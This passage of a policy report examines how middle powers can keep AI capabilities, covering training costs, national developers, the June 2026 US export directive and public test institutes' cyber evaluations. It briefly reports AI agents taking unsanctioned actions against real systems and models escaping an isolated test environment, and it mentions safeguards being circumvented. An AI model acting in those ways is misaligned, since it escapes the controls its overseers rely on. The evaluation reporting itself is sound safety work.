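Meanwhile the old model gets much cheaper to reproduce, because better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to match its ability. The rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction per year. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

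Comparing individual models shows why the range is so wide. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, about the same as Grok 4 half a year earlier, with roughly 1/86 of the training compute. But it used about 1/11 as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored slightly higher than both. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for both American models as speculative.

The table combines the slow end of the range, a threefold fall each year, with the 49% annual improvement in chips. Together they reduce the cost of a fixed ability about 4.5-fold a year, or nearly 90-fold over three years.

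| What the country wants after three years | If the leading model's cost doubles each year | If it grows 3.5 times each year |
|---|---|---|
| A model as good as its old one | $1 million | $1 million |
| A model as good as the leader's of a year ago | $90 million | $270 million |
| A leading model | $800 million | $4.3 billion |

The first row is probably too low. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that by 2026 a developer could reproduce a 2023 model for a few million dollars, even if it originally cost tens of millions to train, which is a much smaller drop than 90-fold. All three rows also leave out the cost of experiments and staff.

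The bottom row applies to a state that needs to match the leader, for instance to find security flaws before an attacker with the best model does. The top row applies to work with a fixed standard, such as translating official documents. A state doing such work can usually download a better model for free, so the low price rarely justifies training one unless the state wants a language or a degree of control that the free models do not offer. The middle row applies to a country that wants its engineers to stay familiar with current methods. If the laboratory can stay a year behind, returning costs between one and three times its old budget.

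A government that only wants to use AI should look at the price of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites evidence that the price of reaching a fixed test score falls about threefold a year through better algorithms and another 1.3-fold through better hardware.

A laboratory that stayed open would have faced the same 8- to 43-fold rise in training costs, so the rise is not a penalty for leaving. If it trained one leading model a year at 3.5 times the previous year's cost, it would have spent $5.9 billion over the three years, compared with $4.3 billion for a laboratory that closed and trained only the last one. With costs doubling each year, the figures are $1.4 billion and $800 million. On training costs alone, leaving and coming back is cheaper. The case for staying has to rest on the staff, unpublished know-how and customers that a laboratory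 loses while it is closed.

### Know-how that stays inside firms

Developers publish less about what drives AI progress than the number of research papers suggests. The Epoch AI essay compares GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. The essay concludes that better training data probably explains much of the progress. Developers rarely share how they prepare that data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the full data recipe.

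One shortcut is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation requires access to a better model, so it helps a country follow the leaders more than pass them. It would also become harder if the leaders cut off foreign users, as happened briefly in June 2026.

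A returning team's knowledge would also go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. Engineers who stopped work that summer would have missed the main source of progress, even if they had forgotten nothing. Lockheed had a similar problem when it switched to a shorter version of its airliner and could use only about 70% of its experience. In AI, though, DeepSeek published its own reasoning method within months, so returning engineers could have read how to do it.

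User data is harder to get from published papers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A national developer with few users would get little of this feedback, much as a shipyard with few orders gets little practice.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The newest barrier is that the leading developers now use their own models to build the next ones, which has no close parallel in shipyards or chip plants. From August to October 2026, the independent evaluator METR examined how much this had accelerated research at Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed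 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more researchers must get done for the pace of AI progress to double. Models improve through more training compute and more efficient methods. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of efficiency improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must get 4 to 9 times as much done. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report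 informally.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes attributing the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test will also buy more computing power to test them. After accounting for this added computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

Under both explanations, hiring experienced people helps a returning country less than it helped Britain's submarine yard. If AI does most of the work, the leader has an advantage because its staff can use its best models before anyone else. If experiments matter more, the country needs a very large research cluster. Some of the know-how also stays secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential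 information that could accelerate other AI developers".

So far, however, the leaders have not pulled away. If AI-assisted research were already shutting out followers, the lag of open-weight models should be growing, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than DeepSeek-R1 had been almost two years earlier. Followers can use AI in their research too. The comparison may understate their lag because it counts only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. If the leader moves twice as fast, a follower four months behind is missing what used to be eight months of progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

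### Well-funded firms that fell behind

Money and chips have not been enough to keep a firm among the leading AI developers. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has the largest known AI data centre. By June 2026, according to Leicht, it was renting computing power to Anthropic.

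Meta comes closest to an actual return. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the best closed model. The timeline of key open-weight releases in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists nothing from Meta after that. In 2025 the company set up a new laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, a level Anthropic had reached two months earlier. In June 2026 Leicht still described the laboratory as troubled.

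Meta returned to within two months of the frontier in under two years. But it had kept its data centres, its advertising revenue and many of its engineers, much as the United States kept its weapons laboratories after it stopped making Fogbank. A middle power that closed its only model developer would have far less to rebuild with.

### No country has tried to come back

There is almost no record of a state regaining a lost AI capability, so the cases come from companies. Most are American or Chinese, and few had ever stopped developing AI. People also remember the successes, as with POSCO, and nobody has counted the start-ups that raised money in 2023 and failed.

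Nobody has measured how quickly an idle AI team loses its skill, so there is no reason to assume that Lockheed's loss of 4% a month applies. The learning curve is also hard to apply to AI because it is based on the number of units produced, such as aircraft or wafers, while an AI developer trains few leading models and learns mostly from experiments between them. The finding that people matter more than buildings applies better, though the rising importance of research compute weakens it.

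The AI trends also rest on limited data. Epoch AI's figure of 3.5-fold annual cost growth covers the period since 2020, Raschka's lags begin in May 2024, and METR studied a single company. Estimating what a country would pay to return in three years therefore means projecting the lag over a longer period than Raschka's data cover. If cost growth slowed from 3.5 times a year to 2, a three-year return would cost less than a fifth as much.

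## National AI programmes: keeping a developer of frontier models

Until June 2026, the risk of relying on another country's AI models was mostly theoretical. Then the American government cut off foreign access to the strongest models on the market for more than two weeks.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Winter-Levy notes that Anthropic had recently extended its Mythos programme to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

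Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

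The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is correct, the order withheld an ability that foreigners could get elsewhere.

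Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order for the government to vet advanced models before release, though companies could decline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

Americans got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over Mythos access for its foreign partners. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new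 GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and later dropped that restriction too (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### What remained in December

The settlement left the government free to issue another such order. Anthropic also promised to give American agencies expanded early access to future models that matter for national security. It made no such promise to other governments in that announcement, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

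The newest American export rule has required a licence since 19 November to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean model developer can. The rule also requires licences for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the aim is to stop buyers using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

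A company can also choose to hold a model back. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the delay.

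This pause applies equally to Americans and foreigners and does not take existing models away. But it can widen the gap between the models Anthropic has and those anyone else can buy. The company plans to wait only 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

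### The developers that middle powers have

Mistral, based in Paris, is the best-known developer outside the United States and China. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. It said it trained Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model released that December, on 3,000 Nvidia chips.

Cohere in Toronto sells models to businesses and governments, and in 2024 Canada promised it up to C$240 million for computing power. Leicht now counts Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha as one organisation. Aleph Alpha was once the country's main hope for a national language model, but in 2024 it shifted from competing with its own large models to helping customers use AI, including models made by others. The German government has since paid for smaller research efforts, including SOOFI, a €20 million project to build an open model.

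In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams, including groups led by Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to compete in a contest and share support worth about 530 billion won (roughly $380 million). It planned to drop teams at regular reviews until two remained, and set a target of 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including Naver's, which had drawn criticism for reusing a component of a Chinese open model. Excluding borrowed parts is a poor way to get a good product at a low price, but it makes sense if the aim is to have engineers who can train a model from scratch.

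Japan has subsidised computing time for its model developers since 2024. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a plan to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a new company that would build a large domestic model. That is less than half of what the state has put into the chipmaker Rapidus. Switzerland's programme is smaller and more academic. Its two federal universities of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025 and documented its training data.

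These teams can train a model, which most countries cannot do, but CNAS found that they lag far behind the frontier. The difference in resources is large enough to explain much of the lag. Leicht estimates that buying roughly half of the middle powers' AI developers would cost $25 billion, which implies that all of them together are worth about $50 billion. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove.

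### Two British decisions to let go

Britain once had a stronger position. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was among the world's leading AI laboratories when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The British government did not try to stop the sale.

Much of DeepMind's capability stayed in Britain after Google bought it. The company kept its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, and later produced AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google also covered its losses, which reached about £470 million in 2018, more than the purchase price. An independent DeepMind would have had to find that money elsewhere, and no British investor or ministry was offering anything similar at the time.

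Britain gave up control of the laboratory. Its American owner decides what it works on and who may use the results, just as TSMC decides what its plants in Japan make. The June directive revealed a further risk, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. A similar order against a Google model might cut off British researchers in London from a system they had helped to build, though lawyers could dispute whether such a model counts as American.

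In April 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, whose original aims included a sovereign capability. That sum would have paid for roughly one leading training run at the time. The taskforce soon concentrated on safety testing instead, and in November it became what Leicht calls the world's first AI safety institute.

The second decision looks sound on cost alone. Training costs have grown so fast that a British state model from 2023 would now be obsolete unless the government had kept multiplying its budget. The DeepMind sale is harder to judge. If the laboratory had stayed independent, it might have run out of money, or it might have found other backers and become the frontier developer that no middle power has today.

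### Buying access

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers need the best AI but cannot build it, so they should buy it under agreements that governments negotiate with several developers. They need the best because they compete with others who will have it. A bank loses business to a rival with a better model, and a ministry has to defend its networks against attackers who may be using models close to the frontier.

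Leicht distinguishes three risks for the buyer. Sellers can raise prices, which a buyer can guard against by building software that works with models from more than one company. Sellers can also ration supply when computing power is short. A buyer can't stockpile AI like oil, so it should spread its contracts across providers in different places and have some data centres of its own. Finally, a foreign government can cut off access completely. To prepare for that, Leicht recommends secure domestic computing for the most sensitive uses and a weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback.

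The June directive is the best objection to this plan. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but complied the same evening, so a contract would not have protected anyone. Buying from two American companies would have helped less than it seems, because the government also restricted OpenAI's newest model.

Supporters answer that buyers should also build bargaining power. Winter-Levy recommends finding a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, an input that American companies need, and argues that this would help in almost every future. The Dutch have one in ASML. Such leverage can deter a government only if it weighs the consequences of a cut-off, and according to Leicht, the officials behind the June order did not seriously consider its effects on allies. Leverage may still get access restored sooner, although in June Washington lifted the controls within 18 days for reasons that had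 more to do with American companies than with allied pressure.

A country that only buys AI models keeps people who can negotiate contracts, build software around the models and check whether they work, but no one who can train a model. Denmark buys its banknotes in a similar way, though AI has fewer sellers and, unlike banknotes, cannot be stored.

### A national model as a fallback

A country can instead support a developer that stays some months or years behind the leaders. Features and Targets' essay *Against Comparative Advantage* uses the example of the steelmaker POSCO to argue for national models. But POSCO was learning to make a product that changed slowly, whereas by the time a model developer matches today's leader, there will be a different leader.

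Training models that stay a year behind the leaders costs only about a tenth as much as matching them, though experiments and staff are additional costs.

Leicht argues that such "fast-followers" do not solve the problem governments are paying them to solve, whether or not the United States keeps selling its best models. If it does, a country would do better to import them. If it restricts access, a follower can no longer copy them, because it cannot train on their outputs or even see what they can do. A weaker model is also poor protection against an attacker who has the best one.

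The dilemma is strong, but it leaves out the kind of cut-off that actually happened, which was short and covered only the newest models. A tax office or hospital that loses its usual model needs a substitute until access returns, and a model from the previous year will often do. Leicht accepts a version of this, suggesting that a company like Mistral could be a shared fallback for European allies, and that followers are useful where frontier capability does not matter or where the training data are too sensitive to share.

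A more practical worry is that governments that own or sponsor a national champion may push public bodies and firms to use it even when alternatives are better. Leicht sees signs of this in France, where civil servants have to use a domestic video-call system that often fails. The champion also gives ministers a reason to put off harder choices, because its progress reports always sound promising. A captive market can also leave producers uncompetitive, as with American merchant shipyards.

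A fallback developer keeps a country's ability to build models in working order. It retains engineers who have trained models, the routines they share and a few demanding customers. Some of the engineers can later move to a test institute or a ministry. But they may work at so small a scale that they learn little about large models.

### A joint developer for $500 billion

In *The Moonshot*, written the weekend after the June directive, Leicht works out what it would take for middle powers to have their own frontier developer. No single country could afford one. The likely founders of a joint one are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend too much on American security guarantees.

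| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid connections | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

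The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, or about $125 billion a year. That is roughly half a percent of the combined output of the European Union, Canada and Australia, so the coalition could raise the money if it wanted to. Some of the items are rough estimates. Leicht budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but at those rates they would cost only $3 billion to $5 billion over four years. The difference barely changes the total, which is mostly chips and data centres.

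Leicht expects a rudimentary model within months of the first data centres opening and, if things go well, a frontier model within two years of the launch. The new developer would depend on hiring people from the American laboratories, because they know unpublished methods. But the laboratories are dividing their work into more secretive units, so each new hire may know fewer of these methods.

The greatest obstacle is that nearly all the chips come from an American company, and the US government could block their export. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold ASML's machines and other inputs in response. This would use up bargaining power that could otherwise secure access to American models. A coalition could also collapse if the United States offered one member a better deal.

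If the coalition did build a frontier model, it would soon have to pay for the next one, since by Leicht's own account a frontier model helps for only about three months. American developers fund new models with revenue from a huge market, while the joint developer would begin with government customers and perhaps rules that steer firms towards its products. The new industries that caught up in earlier cases needed around ten years of support, and the sum in the table covers four.

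Leicht writes that some readers will take *The Moonshot* as a plan and others as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that refutes an idea by showing where it leads. The ending favours the second reading, since Leicht concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen" and returns to the case for importing. The essay is therefore consistent with *Import Imperatives*, which sets out the importing policy. *The Moonshot* estimates what the alternative would cost in case that policy fails.

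Leicht also insists that a half-funded version would be worthless, and warns that the European Commission tends to shrink ambitious ideas until they can no longer work. The EU's chip programme fits that description. A failed attempt can still leave something behind, as Europe's chip projects of the 1980s did. A joint AI project would maintain every part of the capability at once, including people, computing power and customers, and some of the people would remain even if it failed. But $500 billion would be a very high price if trained people were the only result.

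### Relying on open-weight models

The cheapest option is to download models that others publish. Nobody can withdraw a file that a government has already copied, so an order like the one in June would not have affected such copies. If Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese model from a company that publishes its weights could already do what had alarmed Washington about Fable. Open models trail the public frontier by months rather than years.

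This approach is vulnerable because it depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. Leicht doubts that American developers will give away their best work while they need revenue, and asks whether Chinese developers will keep publishing once other countries depend on them. The American chip rule of November adds pressure by making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If new open models stopped appearing, the ones already downloaded would keep working but fall further behind every month.

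A country that builds on existing models instead of training its own can still run and adapt them, provided it has enough computing power. Its engineers learn much from adapting a model, but not how to prepare the data for a large training run or fix a run that goes wrong. South Korea's exclusion of borrowed components reflects this difference.

### Matching the choice to the future

The best choice depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy sets out four possibilities for middle powers, which combine the speed of progress with what Carnegie calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The pairings for the other three in the table are inferred from their names, and the last column applies the arguments above.

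| Scenario | Speed of progress | Frontier premium | Most suitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Buying access, backed by bargaining power |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Buying access, with a fallback; a joint developer if access fails |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Open-weight models, with quick adoption |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Open-weight models, perhaps with a national developer |

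A joint developer is most needed in Chokepoint World, where access is scarcest, but it is also hardest to build there, because the leaders are pulling ahead quickly and the United States has the strongest reason to withhold chips. The project has a better chance if progress slows while the premium stays large, because the frontier would advance less during the years of construction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legal limits on how quickly companies may use AI to build more capable AI, which might give followers more time to build.

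A national developer below the frontier makes the most sense when AI progress is slow, because its model stays useful for longer and its engineers' experience goes out of date more slowly. If progress is fast and the premium is small, good models are nearly free and the main risk is adopting them too late, so spending on a national developer could distract from adoption.

The evidence from late 2026 fits more than one scenario. Progress is fast, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that it has accelerated. The premium looks small on public tests but may be much larger for unreleased models that companies use internally. A government that cannot tell which scenario it faces has reason to prefer choices that are useful in several. Contracts with more than one supplier, software that can switch models and stored copies of the best open weights are all cheap compared with keeping a developer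 of frontier models. A small training team is the next most expensive option. It can show its government how large models are made, provided that nobody expects it to reach the frontier.

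## Public test institutes: keeping the ability to evaluate AI models

A country that buys AI models from abroad, or downloads them for free, still has to judge what they can do. Developers test their own models, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that states should test them too, because companies' tests follow no common standard and only governments can run tests that draw on secret knowledge about threats to national security. Britain opened its institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

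### What a state evaluator does

Testers try to draw out the best performance a model is capable of, a process called elicitation. A low score may mean that the model is weak, or that the testers gave it too little help. They therefore give it software tools, several attempts and a long time to work. They measure this allowance in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. In July 2026 AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber risk and that the most informative tests may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

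AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that normally require ten years of security experience. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The other is the cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses that a model has to exploit one after another. AISI usually gives each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

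Running a model through these tests costs little. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, so ten runs cost about $850. At the same price per token, the 70 tasks would cost at most about $750. Most of the expense is probably staff, who have to design the network, check that it works and read through what the model did.

Institutes also need a secure place to run the tests. Schwab and colleagues report that AISI recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Woodward and Rogoyski describe OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had got out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

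Evaluators test safeguards by trying to make a model do things that its developer has trained it to refuse or has blocked with filters. AISI helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 this way, yet researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. A clean test result means only that the testers found no way around the safeguards in the time they had.

The findings then go to ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records an answer in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's role as building evidence to inform government decisions. In November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day and quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. AISI believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than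 people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham said he would seek a G20 agreement in 2027, and his principles for it include independent verification of AI development.

Other politicians have found the institute harder to reach. In a September letter, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

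### Six institutes compared

AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to Britain's public supercomputers. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October. The figures for the other institutes mostly date from around their launch, and some have probably grown since.

| Institute | Money and staff | Access to models | Published work |
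|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Test results for named models |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Voluntary | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Japan | Part of a government IT agency | Voluntary, with a cooperation agreement with Anthropic (2025) | Guides to evaluation and to attacking safeguards |
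| South Korea | About 30 staff planned (2024) | Voluntary | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the university centre that became the institute (2022) | Voluntary | Led joint tests in ten languages |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff across all its work (2025) | Legal power to demand access | A code of practice for developers |

On these figures, Britain spends roughly twelve times as much a year as Canada planned to. But its greatest advantage may be access to frontier models before release. ITPro's *Reports* quotes Narayan calling this access "really, really unique", shared only with the United States. An institute without early access can still test a model once it is on sale, but like any other customer, the institute may face the developer's safeguards and usage limits.

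By contrast, the EU has legislated for evaluation but has had to look outside for some of the expertise. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public evaluation body in the study lacked the power to act on what it found. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a model and to fine its developer. These powers are due to take effect in August 2026. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing.

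The EU's problem is probably harder to fix than Britain's. A parliament can pass a law within a year or two, and Narayan has said that Britain would consider regulation to force testing if necessary. An experienced testing team takes longer to build, and a right to inspect models is of little use without one.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch.

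One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the benchmark records how far it gets. The model first has to reach the faulty code and make it crash, then read and change the program's memory, and finally run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome.

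Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of hacking ability, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). They reached the final stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

The other test was The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to move through about 20 machines. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs.

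Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, its true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 45%. For seven successes, the range is about 35% to 93%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts progress in failed attempts. On both measures, Kimi K3 is well behind the leaders but ahead of earlier open models.

The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the end. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

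The comparison may also make Kimi K3 look less useful to attackers than it is. The assessors tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal could therefore use nearly all the ability the assessors saw in Kimi K3, but would have to get around the American models' safeguards to use all the ability they saw in those models.

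### What public weights allow

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the model's weights. Moonshot planned to publish them by 27 July, four days after the assessment came out. The institutes had to use a hosted version, and its setup limited them to a selection of their tests. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than the scores of other models. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully after the release. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

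Once a model's weights are public, an institute can run it on its own machines without telling the developer. It can remove the safeguards through further training and study the model's inner workings, as AISI's Model Transparency team does. It can repeat a test years later on the same model, because the developer cannot change or withdraw the institute's copy. The main requirement is hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes of memory.

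With a closed model, the institute needs the developer's cooperation for most of this. The developer has to provide a version without safeguards, allow heavy use and, for early testing, give access to the model before release. An institute that wants to study the weights has to ask for those too.

Public weights also let AISI measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Its summer 2026 study found that on short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and on The Last Ones, those released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag is roughly how long banks or hospitals have to fix their systems before attackers can download models with similar abilities. AISI did not tune its methods to each open model, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

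### How an institute loses its ability

Tests of AI models become useless quickly. In March 2026, no public model could finish a realistic simulated attack on a company, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one such simulation, The Last Ones. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed it.

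AISI had meanwhile begun building harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security and no planted route to the end. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, so results on the test went from no successes to success in every completed run with almost no warning.

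An old test can still be useful for measuring models behind the frontier. The Last Ones is no longer hard for the best models, but in July it could still show how far Kimi K3 trailed them. An institute that stopped making new tests, however, would know less and less about the frontier, and within a year it might be unable to tell the leading models apart.

Staff are harder to replace than tests. Leicht's plan for a joint frontier developer allows $5 million to $8 million a year for each senior researcher. At those rates, AISI's annual budget of £66 million (roughly $88 million) would pay for 11 to 17 people. Public institutes therefore cannot match the highest offers and have to attract people in other ways, such as their mission or early access to models. This can work, since some of AISI's senior early hires came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but those people can also go back. Evidence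 from German universities suggests that losing a few leading researchers would do lasting damage.

A test institute can lose access to models faster than its other capabilities. Four days after the June 2026 directive cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a few organisations with access to them before release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also records the reply that the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to comply. Early access had let Britain look for risks in advance, but it did not guarantee that testers could use the models again later.

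Voluntary access also depends on the developer's country. In a 2025 statement published by UK Parliament, the British government praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, but said that it needed to scrutinise all models, whatever country they came from. AISI can test Chinese models thoroughly if the developers publish the weights. If the developers stopped publishing them, AISI would need help from companies that have much less reason to provide it.

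### Whether a state can judge models without building any

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it. Firms differ in this ability because it depends on what they already know, much of which they learn from their own research. Research therefore leads to new products and also helps a firm understand other people's work. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to notice later opportunities and never catch up.

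If the same is true of governments, a state that has never trained a model will struggle to judge one. Britain's defence ministry struggled to judge submarines after it cut the team of engineers who oversaw the builders. Denmark's central bank, which specifies and checks banknotes that others print, still had to hire a company to help design its new series.

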